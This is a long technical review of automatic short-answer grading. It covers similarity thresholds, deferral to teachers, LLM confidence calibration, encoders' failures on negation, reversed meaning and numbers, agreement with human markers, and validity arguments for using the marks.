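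The difficulty of the questions probably explains most of the difference in accuracy. The German statistics exam resembles the medical ones because its answers are short and many students write the same thing. With ten references per question and no deferral, the software reached a weighted F1 of 0.91 on the statistics exam, not far below ACTA's 0.93 with 20 references and almost no deferral. This comparison is rough because the two F1 scores may be calculated differently. On ASAP-SAS, where every answer is different and there are three or four possible marks, ten or fifteen more references would hardly close the gap.

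Whether it is practical for a school to mark more reference answers depends on whether it reuses its questions. A testing board can mark 142 answers once and use them to grade thousands of students. If a teacher with a class of 30 marks ten answers as references and then half of the other 20, the computer grades only ten answers per question.

### Whether the accuracy includes the teacher's marks

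Published figures for deferral can overstate the quality of the automatic marks if they include the teacher's marks, as those of Boonsarngsuk and colleagues did. Bexte and colleagues leave deferred answers out of their scores because they want to guarantee a certain quality for every student. Funayama and colleagues set a limit that applies to the human and automatic marks combined.

*Down the Cascades of Omethi* (Zehner, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 3.8 million answers to the PISA tests in eleven languages. The system first looks for matching text, then tries fine-tuned language models, and leaves the remaining answers to humans. It reduced manual marking by 71% on average. Agreement with human marks, measured by kappa, was 0.957 when the human-marked answers were included and 0.804 for the automatic marks alone.

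### Deferral with language models in 2026

Large language models that mark answers directly don't produce a similarity score, so researchers need another way to measure uncertainty. They can prompt the model to rate its confidence, use the probability it assigns to its chosen mark, or run it several times on the same answer and count how often the marks agree.

A model's stated confidence, its probabilities and the agreement between its runs all tend to be too high. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on three collections of science answers. Average accuracy was between 69% and 78%, yet 86% of the stated confidences and probabilities were above 0.8, and all five runs gave the same mark in 89.5% of cases. With a tolerated error of 5%, the best models could mark only 11% to 20% of the answers automatically. These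 models are weaker than the best ones now available, so the share should be higher today.

Agreement between runs is a particularly weak guarantee when an error occurs before the marking starts. *What a difference two years make* (2026) describes a handwritten physics exam from 2024 in which the software kept a score if repeated runs gave nearly the same total. This rule retained 212 of 252 exams. But if the software misread a student's handwriting the same way in each run, it could produce the same wrong score every time.

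Agreement can still save a lot of work. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark the answers of 46 students to 130 questions, 20 times each. Low agreement was a good sign that a mark was wrong. Replacing those marks with human ones improved accuracy and took 40% to 90% less human time than marking everything by hand. A second analysis with stronger models suggested that a reasoning model such as GPT-5 might not need human review at all.

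Calibration makes a model's confidence correspond to how often it is right. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, have a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model give each possible mark y a score z, and convert the scores into probabilities with

p(y) = e^(z_y/T) / Σ e^(z/T)

where the sum runs over all possible marks. They choose the number T on marked answers so that, for example, marks with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If three marks have scores of 0, −2 and −4, the first has a probability of 0.87 with T = 1 and 0.67 with T = 2. The chosen mark stays the same, but with a minimum confidence of 0.80 the software now defers the answer. The best T was 0.337 for a data mining course and 1.816 for engineering questions, so a value from one course can be badly wrong for another.

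According to the paper's abstract, the system marked 35% to 65% of answers with a QWK of at least 0.80 across three datasets. The detailed results support this for only two of them. After the model had learned from corrections, QWK was 0.882 on 35% of the data mining answers (only about 46 answers) and 0.840 on 45% of the engineering answers. On SciEntsBank, QWK peaked at 0.764 and fell to 0.410 in the next round. The corrections were existing marks, not marks given by teachers using the system.

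The same team (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) followed up in *CHiLLER* by testing the method on a later exam in the data mining course. The software deferred 29 of 180 answers, including 9 of the 12 it had misgraded by two marks or more. Its mark matched the teacher's exactly on 82.1% of the answers it kept and 34.5% of those it deferred. The model was overconfident on the new exam when calibrated on earlier years of the course, so the team calibrated it on marked answers from the exam itself.

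That calibration takes a lot of marking. Of the exam's 976 answers, the team used 657 to adapt the model and 139 to calibrate it. A teacher would mark those and the 29 deferred answers, 825 in total, leaving 151 for the software. The saving would be much larger in a course with several thousand answers, if the number needed for training stayed the same.

Embeddings can also help identify which of a language model's marks a teacher should check. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) sorted about 456 marked SciEntsBank answers into clusters by their embeddings and used entropy to measure how mixed the marks in each cluster were. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are right, 0.47 if nine are right and one is wrong, and 1 if they are evenly split. A new answer that falls in a mixed cluster is doubtful even if the language model's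 confidence in its mark is high. Accuracy rose from 0.704 to about 0.900 when humans took the 40% of answers that were most doubtful on a combination of cluster entropy, the model's confidence and the answer's length. Without cluster entropy, accuracy rose more slowly.

A similarity grader could use the same information. Suppose an answer has a similarity of 0.96 to a right reference and 0.95 to a wrong one. ACTA's rule would pass it because 0.96 is above the threshold, although the evidence for failing it is almost as strong. One confidence measure that Funayama and colleagues tested accounts for this. It divides the distance to the nearest answer with a different mark by the sum of that distance and the distance to the nearest answer with the same mark. Here the distances are 0.05 and 0.04 (one minus each similarity), so the result is 0.05/0.09, or 0.56. That is barely above the 0.50 of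 an exact tie, so the answer would go to the teacher.

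## Errors that similarity makes

Deferral helps when an answer's similarity is close to a threshold, but a wrong answer can also have a very high similarity. Most wrong answers are about the same subject as the right one and repeat many of its words. If the reference answer is "plants absorb carbon dioxide", the wrong answer "plants do not absorb carbon dioxide" uses all four of its words, while the correct answer "they take in CO2" uses none of them.

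Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured word overlap in a small set of sentence pairs. Sentences with reversed meanings shared about 72% of their words, while complete rewordings with the same meaning shared only about 6%. A writer can reverse a statement by adding or replacing a word or two, but restating it takes new words. An encoder that depends heavily on wording will therefore tend to place the reversal closer to the original than the rewording.

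Frias also tested the answer checker in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building software that uses language models. By default, the checker accepts any answer with a similarity of at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, and its acceptance rate for right answers was at most 17.5 percentage points higher. The test sentences were instructions and hypotheses rather than student answers, so error rates in a school could be quite different.

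### Swapped words and reversed causes

Some wrong answers contain exactly the same words as the right one. Suppose a simple program gives each word a fixed vector and averages them. "The" is (0, 1), "Earth" is (5, 1), "orbits" is (1, 4) and "Sun" is (4, 3). For "the Earth orbits the Sun", the sum is

(0, 1) + (5, 1) + (1, 4) + (0, 1) + (4, 3) = (10, 10)

and dividing by five words gives (2, 2). "The Sun orbits the Earth" adds the same five vectors in a different order, so its average is also (2, 2). The cosine is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. Better word vectors wouldn't help, because the order of addition never changes a sum. The program would also give a cosine of 1 to "falling demand caused prices to fall" and "falling prices caused demand to fall", which reverses cause and effect.

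Transformers avoid this exact tie because each word's vector depends on the words around it. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared averaged BERT vectors before and after shuffling a text. The cosine was 0.890 when blocks of eight words stayed together and 0.724 when every word moved. BERT's average therefore reflects word order, but a completely scrambled text still scores as fairly similar to the original. Swapping "Earth" and "Sun" is a much smaller change, so it would probably lower the cosine by less.

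Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 encoders, including LaBSE, on changes of this size. Their software altered one aspect of a sentence's meaning. They then counted how often an encoder placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. For "the snake bites the tiger", one paraphrase is "a tiger is being bitten by a serpent". The examples below show each kind of change applied to "the big snake bites the tiger":

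| Change | Altered sentence | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | The small snake bites the tiger | 31% |
| Negation | The big snake doesn't bite the tiger | 29% |
| Swapped roles | The tiger bites the big snake | 21% |
| Missing part | The big snake bites | 10% |
| More general word | The big animal bites the tiger | 9% |

A grader that passes answers above a similarity threshold could do worse than these figures suggest. Even when the encoder ranks the paraphrase first, both sentences may be similar enough to the original to pass.

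### Negation and opposites

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, uses the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave this sentence a similarity of 0.82 to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" and 0.94 to its own negation. A grader with a threshold of 0.90 would accept the negation and reject the paraphrase. Across nine encoders, the negation scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and only one encoder scored the paraphrase as high as the negation.

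The encoders did better on a larger set of close paraphrases, where eight of them ranked the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average. They had more trouble when sentences combined negation with opposites, as in "not bad" and "good". They chose the correct paraphrase from three options 59% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The best encoder in the study, the larger gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%.

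Opposites can be as hard to detect as negation. In Frias's test of a check on rewritten instructions, an instruction about patients with chest tightness was changed from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. A similar error can occur with reference answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) gives an example where the negation of a reference answer was closer to the reference than any other text except the conclusion of a language model's answer.

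The 2026 test by Michail and colleagues seems to contradict these results, because negation was the easiest of its four changes to detect. Word overlap probably explains most of the difference. Michail and colleagues compared the original and altered English sentences with a translation in another language, so shared words gave the altered sentence no advantage. In the test by Li and colleagues, the altered sentence often shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did.

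LaBSE's results fit this explanation. It had the highest score of the 29 encoders, 0.97 out of 1, on paraphrases that kept most of the original wording, but scored only 0.54 on paraphrases with more varied wording. Frias found something similar. With the amount of shared wording matched, the two strongest encoders ranked a randomly chosen paraphrase above a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

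Current encoders represent negation, but differences in wording can hide it. Graders usually face this harder case, since most students reuse the reference answer's wording and good students often use their own words.

### Numbers and symbols

Embedding similarity may miss a wrong number, such as when a student writes "the bulb uses 400 watts" instead of "the bulb uses 40 watts". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and the older type of encoder averaged 51%. Accuracy was highest for simple decimals such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better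 than guessing for four-digit whole numbers.

Grading is usually easier than this, because the reference contains the right number and the encoder doesn't have to work out that 20 is more than 15. But the encoder still has to distinguish two numbers in nearly identical sentences, and another experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that this is hard too. They put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, because the surrounding words determined most of each vector. The numbers were further apart when embedded without the sentence.

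The way a student writes a number can also affect the grade. Accuracy varied by up to 12 percentage points between number formats, so an encoder may not represent 8% and 0.08 as the same value.

### Missing parts, contradictions and other routes

If the reference is "respiration uses glucose and oxygen", a student who writes "respiration uses glucose" has left out half of the answer but kept most of the sentence. The encoders in the study by Li and colleagues were fairly good at ranking such sentences below a paraphrase. The incomplete answer may still pass, because leaving out half of the answer may not lower the similarity enough to put it below the threshold.

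An added contradiction is harder to catch because the student's answer still contains the whole correct answer. Suppose the reference for "Why does the Moon shine?" is "the Moon reflects light from the Sun", and a student adds "and makes its own light". Using plain word counts, the dot product is 10 and the vectors have lengths of 3 and 4, so the cosine is 10/12, or 0.83. The correct answer "sunlight bounces off it" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. An encoder would score that correct answer much higher, but the cosine has no special penalty for a false addition, and a true but unnecessary remark could lower the score just as much.

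Grading by similarity can also fail correct answers. For "Find 15% of 80 and explain your method", the reference might be "multiply 80 by 0.15 to get 12". A student who writes "10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so it's 12" is right but describes different steps, so the answer may score too low. A second reference answer fixes this if the teacher thinks of the other method in advance. Spelling mistakes can cause either kind of error, because the encoder splits an unfamiliar spelling into different word pieces, which may change the answer's vector a little or a lot.

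### The errors in 300 Classtime answers

Schneider and colleagues read 300 question-answer pairs to see what went wrong. In mathematics, the grader often accepted wrong answers that were close to the reference. It accepted 7/80 when the correct answer was 7/40, and "(3y-4)(y^+7)", which is missing an exponent, when the correct answer was "(3y-4)(y^2+7)".

The similarity grader treated typos inconsistently. It accepted "a poem was being writen" and "man's clothes" for "men's clothes", which the teachers had marked wrong, but rejected "unistall" for "uninstall", which the teacher had accepted. The teachers also differed from one another, as some accepted typos in language questions that others didn't. A grader trained on all their marks can't match every teacher's policy unless its input identifies the teacher who set the question.

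Teachers made some of the errors. They marked two answers wrong that matched the reference exactly, and two of their other marks were debatable. One reference had "treue", the German word for loyalty, instead of "true". It isn't clear whether the 300 pairs were a general sample or only cases where the grader and teacher disagreed. In a general sample, they would have disagreed on about 40 pairs, so the two clear mistakes would account for about 5% of the disagreements. If all 300 were disagreements, the two mistakes would account for less than 1%. Either way, most of the errors were the grader's. Schneider and colleagues don't give a count for each type of error, so their examples don't show which type is most common.

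The 7/80 error is consistent with their finding that numeric answers had less than half the error rate of other types, because most numeric answers are easy to grade. There are few ways to write a correct number, so many right answers match the reference exactly, and many wrong ones are far off. Suppose 50 of 100 numeric answers match exactly, 40 are far off and 10 are near misses. A grader that passes six of the near misses and grades everything else correctly has an error rate of 6%, but it is wrong on 60% of the near misses.

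Two other differences may help explain why the Classtime grader did so much better with numbers than the encoders Deng and colleagues studied. It had been trained on millions of marked answers, many of them from mathematics. Also, if its test set included random answers to other questions, many of these would have been words, which are easy to reject when the reference is a number.

### What a transformer grader responds to

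Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, altered student answers to find out which features affect the mark. Their grader uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It reads the student's answer and the reference together and predicts "correct" or "incorrect", so the results apply only indirectly to graders that compare separate embeddings. They used two collections of science answers, Beetle and SciEntsBank. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers the grader still accepted, for new answers to familiar questions:

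| Change to the answer | Beetle | SciEntsBank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Words shuffled | 58.5% | 70.4% |
| Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, shuffled | 38.0% | 62.5% |
| Nouns removed | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| Adverbs removed, including "not" | 73.8% | 73.8% |

Word order mattered much more on Beetle than on SciEntsBank. Willms and Padó suggest this is because many Beetle questions are about electrical circuits, where it matters what connects to what. On SciEntsBank, the grader accepted most right answers even when they were reduced to key words in jumbled order. A person might accept some of these too, but the study didn't test that.

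The last row doesn't test negation alone, because it mixes "not" with other adverbs and many answers contain neither. The results also don't show whether the grader would detect a "not" added to a correct answer.

The grader had also learned to favor long answers. In Beetle, the median right answer was 54 characters long and the median wrong answer was 41. The grader rejected 90.5% of the wrong answers at their original length, but only 62.4% of much longer versions with the same content. A similarity grader may not have this bias, since extra text usually moves an answer away from a short reference. Students who know a grader's weaknesses could exploit them, so teachers should still read some of the answers that pass.

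### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to check numbers and formulas with ordinary software instead of the encoder. If the reference answer is 7/40, the software can accept 14/80 or 0.175 as equal and reject 7/80, which is 0.0875. It can compare two formulas by evaluating both at several values of y. At y = 2, (3y − 4)(y² + 7) is 2 × 11 = 22, while (3y − 4)(y + 7) is 2 × 9 = 18. Testing only one value could miss the difference, because the two formulas give the same result at y = 0 and y = 1. If the software can't read an expression, such as "(y^+7)", it can send the answer to the teacher.

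These checks run almost instantly but take some work to set up. The teacher has to decide how much rounding to allow and whether to require units. The form of the answer can matter too. The Classtime question asked students to factor y²(3y − 4) + 7(3y − 4), which equals the right answer for every y even before it is factored, so the software would need a second check that the student had factored it.

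To catch negation, opposites and added contradictions, a school can add a model that reads the reference and the student's answer together and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. Li and colleagues ran such a model on their altered sentences and kept only those it rated more than 90% likely to be contradictions. Two people then checked 200 of these and found that at least 98% had a different meaning. This suggests that a warning is usually right when the model gives a high probability, but the check didn't measure how many contradictions the model misses.

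Frias got less encouraging results with a contradiction model, which ranked faithful rewordings above altered instructions 83% of the time on one set of texts but 53% on a separately written set, where guessing would give 50%. The second set had only 40 texts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. Since the model is unreliable, it makes sense to send the answers it flags to a teacher rather than fail them automatically. This requires an extra model run for each answer and more marking by the teacher.

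Comparing an answer with the reference part by part, as described earlier for questions worth several points, makes omissions easier to detect. It should also help with small changes, because encoders detect them better in short texts. But a student who names every part and then adds a contradiction still gets full marks, unless the software also checks for parts of the answer that match nothing in the reference. Splitting can also separate a cause from its effect, so that the software finds both "demand fell" and "prices fell" whichever one the student says caused the other.

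Another option is to adjust the encoder's output. Cao's method leaves the model unchanged and reweights the positions in its vectors to better separate paraphrases from negations. It calculates how much each position adds to the cosine with the paraphrase, subtracts how much it adds to the cosine with the negation, and gives more weight to positions where this difference is larger on average.

Suppose a reference answer has the vector (4, 1), a paraphrase (2, 2) and a negation (4, −1). The negation is slightly closer to the reference, with a cosine of 0.88 compared with 0.86 for the paraphrase. If the software doubles the second number in every vector, the vectors become (4, 2), (2, 4) and (4, −2). The paraphrase is now closer, with a cosine of 0.80 compared with 0.60 for the negation.

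With 200 training examples, this raised average accuracy on the three-option test from 59% to 74%. The examples have to resemble the task, though. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the same test by only about 2 percentage points and reduced agreement with human similarity ratings by about one point on a 100-point scale. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes a more resource-intensive approach and trains the encoder itself on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model. A school can also replace the encoder with a large language model that marks the answer directly.

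### A small test set for teachers

A teacher can test a grader for these errors by altering one reference answer in eight ways. Suppose the question is "How does water's volume change when it freezes, and why does ice float?" and the reference answer is "Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water."

| Type | Altered answer | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so ice is not less dense than liquid water. | Wrong |
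| Reversed cause and effect | Ice is less dense than liquid water, so water expands by about 9% when it freezes. | Wrong |
| Opposite | Water shrinks by about 9% when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | Wrong |
| Changed number | Water expands by about 90% when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. | Wrong |
| Missing part | Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. | Wrong |
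| Added contradiction | Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. A litre of ice weighs more than a litre of water. | Wrong |
| Another route | A litre of water makes about 1.09 litres of ice with the same weight, so a litre of ice weighs less. | Right |
| Spelling | Water expands by abuot 9% when it freezes, so ice is less dence than liquid water. | Right |

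The teacher then compares the lowest similarity of the two right answers with the highest similarity of the six wrong ones. If a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, no single threshold can mark both correctly. The teacher can choose a repair to try based on the type of wrong answer. For example, if "90%" passes, the question needs a number check. With two thresholds, the most serious failures are wrong answers above the upper one, because no teacher will see them.

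Testing one question can reveal a weakness but not how common it is. Ten typical questions give 80 test answers and take only an hour or two of work. It helps if a colleague writes some of the answers, because results can differ between test sets. One repair that Frias tried averaged 75% accuracy across faithful and altered sentences in one set of test texts, but only 53% in another set that was written separately. The altered answers are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because they include far more near misses than a real class would produce.

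## Agreement with human markers and what the marks measure

A school that has tested a grader for typical errors still has to decide how much to trust its marks. That depends on whether the grader gives an answer the same mark each time, whether its marks agree with those of human markers, and whether the marks measure what students know.

A similarity grader with a fixed encoder and threshold always gives the same text the same mark. The mark can change if a company updates an encoder that the school uses over the internet, or if the software picks its reference answers at random. Consistency doesn't show that the marks are correct, because a program that fails every answer is also consistent. It also applies only to identical texts. The grader may give different marks to "Heat leaves your hand faster" and "your fingers lose warmth more quickly", and it will then repeat that difference every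 time.

Human markers are less consistent than software. Shin, Andersen and colleagues, in *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses in 2016 ePIRLS*, give an example from ePIRLS, an international test of online reading for children in their fourth year of school. In Dubai, 48 children answered one question with "she kept working hard as a general doctor". Human markers gave 33 of them partial credit, as the scoring guide required, and the other 15 full credit. Software that gave all 48 partial credit would follow the guide but agree with the human marks on only 69% of these answers.

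### How often two people agree

*An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) describes unusually careful marking at the NBME. The board took 100 multiple-choice questions, removed the options, and put the questions in a real exam for medical students, who could write up to 60 characters per answer. Three physicians read a sample of the answers to each question and wrote a scoring rubric. Two nurse practitioners and two physician assistants then applied the rubrics independently. On average, a pair of these markers gave the same mark to 98% of the answers.

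Trained markers can also agree on longer explanations. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026), two biology education experts checked high-school students' answers for ten specific points. The questions asked why smoking or anaemia makes exercise harder. The experts marked some earlier answers together before working separately. They then disagreed on an average of 0.20 of the ten points per answer for one question and 0.29 for the other, so they agreed on 97% to 98% of decisions.

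PISA expects its markers to agree on 92% of answers in each subject. The two markers of the North Texas answers, who had no scoring rubric, gave the same mark 58% of the time. Some of the difference comes from the 0-to-5 scale, since six possible marks leave more room for disagreement than two. A teacher who marks alone without a written scheme would probably agree with another marker on fewer than 92% of answers.

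The choice of questions almost certainly also raised the medical agreement figure. The physicians dropped 29 of the 100 questions because they were too ambiguous without the multiple-choice options. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is a fair question above a list of five lab tests, but many answers are defensible without the list.

Repeated answers raise agreement between markers further. Suen and colleagues, who tested ACTA on the same data, report that the 12,508 answers to the remaining 71 questions contained 5,696 different texts. When Mee and colleagues counted each text once, agreement between two markers fell from 98% to 95%. That is about 250 disagreements across all the answers (2% of 12,508) and about 285 across the different texts (5% of 5,696). These numbers are equal within rounding, so nearly all the disagreements must have been about wordings that only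 one student used.

About 65% of the medical answers were right, so two markers who each passed 65% at random would agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, their actual agreement of 98% gives

kappa = (0.98 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.96

If two markers agree on 98% of answers, each is wrong about 1% of the time, assuming they make mistakes independently and at the same rate e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), and setting this to 0.02 gives an e of about 1%. Each marker would therefore match a perfect set of marks 99% of the time. For the medical data, 99% is a fairer baseline for software than 98%, because the final marks came from all four markers, with the physicians deciding any answer on which the four were not unanimous. The 1% is probably a little too low, since two markers who misread a rubric in the same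 way will agree.

### Software on the 71 medical questions

In 2024, Clauser and colleagues reported how well software marked more than 35,000 answers to 71 questions from a high-stakes test for medical students. It agreed with the human marks on 97% to 99% of the answers, depending partly on how many marked answers it had learned from. At the top of that range, it was about as accurate as a single trained marker.

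The software was very probably ACTA. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran ACTA on 36,735 answers to 71 questions from the same board's medicine exam, and it reached an F1 of 0.98. ACTA grades answers by their similarity to answers that experts have already marked, not to a teacher's reference answer. They gave it about 26,000 marked answers, nearly 370 per question.

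In one of their sample questions, a young man has tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and the student has to name the most likely diagnosis. Both "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" are right, although they have no words in common. ACTA's hundreds of marked answers probably include both. A grader with the single reference "Guillain-Barré syndrome" would accept the other name only if the encoder had learned that the two are related.

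Repetition also makes the task easier for software. In the sample of 12,508 answers, 54% repeated an earlier answer exactly, and ordinary text matching could have marked those. If the larger collection was equally repetitive, 97% agreement means at most 375 errors per 12,508 answers. Even if every error involved a different text, the software would have marked at least 93% of the 5,696 different texts correctly. With 99% agreement, the figure is at least 98%. But larger collections are usually more repetitive, because common diagnoses recur, so the true figures for different texts could be lower.

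These results are strong evidence for automatic marking of brief factual answers when a testing board can pay experts to mark hundreds of examples per question. They are much weaker evidence that it would work for a teacher who has one reference answer and wants to grade explanations.

### Reading answers in fourteen languages

The answers in ePIRLS vary more. Shin and colleagues tested automatic marking on the answers that 67,070 children gave in 2016 to 50 questions in 14 languages. This was a feasibility study done afterwards, so the software's marks didn't affect the published results. Neither of the two methods they tried used a teacher's reference answer.

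One method, text matching, ignored punctuation, word endings and word order, so that "The dog runs quickly" and "DOg run quick" counted as the same answer. A new answer got a mark only if it matched at least three earlier answers and at least 92% of those had the same mark. The method marked about a quarter of the answers, and about 97% of those marks were right. That quarter seems to include blank answers, which made up 11% of the total, so the software probably matched only about 14% of all answers by their words.

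The other method used embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Shin and colleagues trained a separate classifier on marked answers for each question, country and language. These classifiers marked every answer and agreed with the human markers 88% of the time on average. QWK averaged about 0.75, but it ranged from 0.48 to 0.97 across questions and was at least 0.75 on only 22 of the 50. An average for the whole test would therefore be a poor guide to whether a school could automate the marking of a particular question.

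Part of the difference between questions comes from how much the wording of answers varies. To measure this, Shin and colleagues drew 100 words at random from all the answers to a question and calculated the share that were distinct, repeating the draw 5,000 times. The median share was 0.47 for questions that asked children to find a stated fact and between 0.62 and 0.67 for those that asked for inference, interpretation or evaluation. When this share was 0.10 higher, the classifiers' accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on average, and the proportion of answers covered by text matching was 7.7 points lower.

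The number of marks available made a larger difference. A child can be partly right on questions worth two or three marks, and the classifiers were less accurate on these. With other features of the questions held equal, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on two-mark questions than on one-mark questions, and 24 points lower on three-mark questions.

### Partly right answers

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues studied partly right answers directly. They collected answers from 152 students to each of the two biology questions. They treated one expert's decisions on the ten points as correct and compared them with those of a second expert, of a Hebrew BERT-type encoder fine-tuned on 669 earlier students' answers, and of several large language models that were given only a few marked examples. None of the systems graded by similarity to a reference answer.

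For the smoking question, these are the average numbers of points, out of ten, on which each marker differed from the first expert:

| Points in the answer | Second expert | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers but got nearly three of the ten decisions wrong on answers with six points. The team also tested the older GPT-4o with five different numbers of examples. On answers with four to seven points, the GPT models' average difference from the expert was more than two points in 47 of 48 comparisons, while the encoder's was never more than 1.5. The second expert's agreement with the first showed no clear drop in the middle of the score range.

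Partly right answers are harder for GPT-5.2 to judge, presumably because students mention an idea without quite stating it. The pattern isn't just a result of how the errors are counted. A marker has ten chances to credit a missing point in an answer with no points, ten chances to overlook a point in an answer with ten, and five chances of each kind in an answer with five. If GPT-5.2 made each kind of error at a constant rate, its figure for five-point answers would be about 0.6, halfway between 1.10 and 0.09, but it was 2.70.

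The other results are less consistent. On the anaemia question, the encoder averaged 1.18 errors on complete answers, more than on answers with four points. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the language models on the smoking question, with an average of 0.91 errors, but by far the worst on the anaemia question, with 3.86, where it did worst on the weakest answers. With 152 students spread over eleven possible scores, the average for each score is based on only about 14 answers. The instructions were written for GPT-4o, and the newest models tested date from late 2025, so current models with better instructions may do better. The same expert marked both the encoder's training answers and the test answers, which gave the encoder an advantage because it could learn that expert's habits.

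These figures count wrong decisions about individual points rather than wrong totals. A marker that credits one missing point and overlooks one that is present makes two errors. The total stays the same, but the student gets wrong feedback on both points.

A similarity grader probably has the same weakness. A partly right answer shares some of its meaning with the reference, so its similarity tends to fall between those of right and wrong answers, where the threshold is. Storing more marked answers might help less than expected with weaker answers, because Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found in earlier work that embeddings spread out as answers get worse. A grader is then less likely to find a marked answer nearby with the same mistake.

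Overall accuracy can hide the problem completely. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers right or wrong. The teacher considers 30 of the answers clearly wrong, 50 clearly right and 20 partly right, and passes some of those 20 but not others. The table gives the number of marks that match the teacher's:

| Type of answer | Answers | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | 30 | 29 | 26 |
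| Partly right | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Clearly right | 50 | 49 | 44 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 88 |

Both graders are 88% accurate overall, but Grader A marks only about half of the partly right answers correctly. If the next class gives 10 clearly wrong answers, 60 partly right and 30 clearly right, and each grader is as accurate on each type as before, Grader A's accuracy falls to 69% while Grader B's rises to 89%. A class that is still learning a topic may give a similar mix of answers.

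The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that automatic scoring of the state reading and writing test met all the performance criteria on a random sample of answers to every question, but did poorly on answers it scored with low confidence. Texas sends those answers to human scorers. A school can find out whether it needs to do the same by reporting accuracy separately for right, wrong and partly right answers.

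### From a mark to a claim about knowledge

Even perfect agreement with a teacher would show only that the software can replace the teacher's marks. Whether those marks show what a student knows is a question of validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, is the main professional guide. It treats validity as how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of test scores. The same marks may therefore be valid for choosing what to revise next week but not for deciding who repeats a year.

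The current edition of the Standards dates from 2014 and has been free to read since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. It is being revised, and AERA and NCME held three joint sessions at their 2026 meetings where members could comment on major proposed changes. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents to an earlier survey asked for the new edition to cover AI and automation.

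Michael Kane, a measurement researcher, developed a practical way to examine such claims, which he called an argument-based approach. It sets out every step from the student's answer to the final decision, and then asks what evidence supports each one. Suppose a student called Mia explains why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one. Her answer has a similarity of 0.91 to the reference and passes, and her teacher decides that she can move on to the next topic. That decision relies on four steps:

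1. Scoring: Mia's answer deserves the mark it got.
2. Generalisation: she would get similar marks on other questions about heat conduction.
3. Extrapolation: someone who gets such marks also understands heat conduction outside the test.
4. Decision: a student with that understanding is ready to move on, and using the marks in this way does more good than harm.

If any step fails, the conclusion doesn't follow, however good the evidence is for the others.

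### Scoring and the choice of questions

Studies of agreement provide evidence for the scoring step, but a grader can agree with a teacher for the wrong reason. Suppose most students who understand the spoon question use the word "conduct" and most of the others don't. A program that only looks for "conduct" might match the teacher on 90% of the answers, yet it would pass "wood conducts heat better than metal". Its accuracy would fall if students who don't understand the topic started using the word. Altered answers like those in the previous section are a better test for this problem than another thousand ordinary answers.

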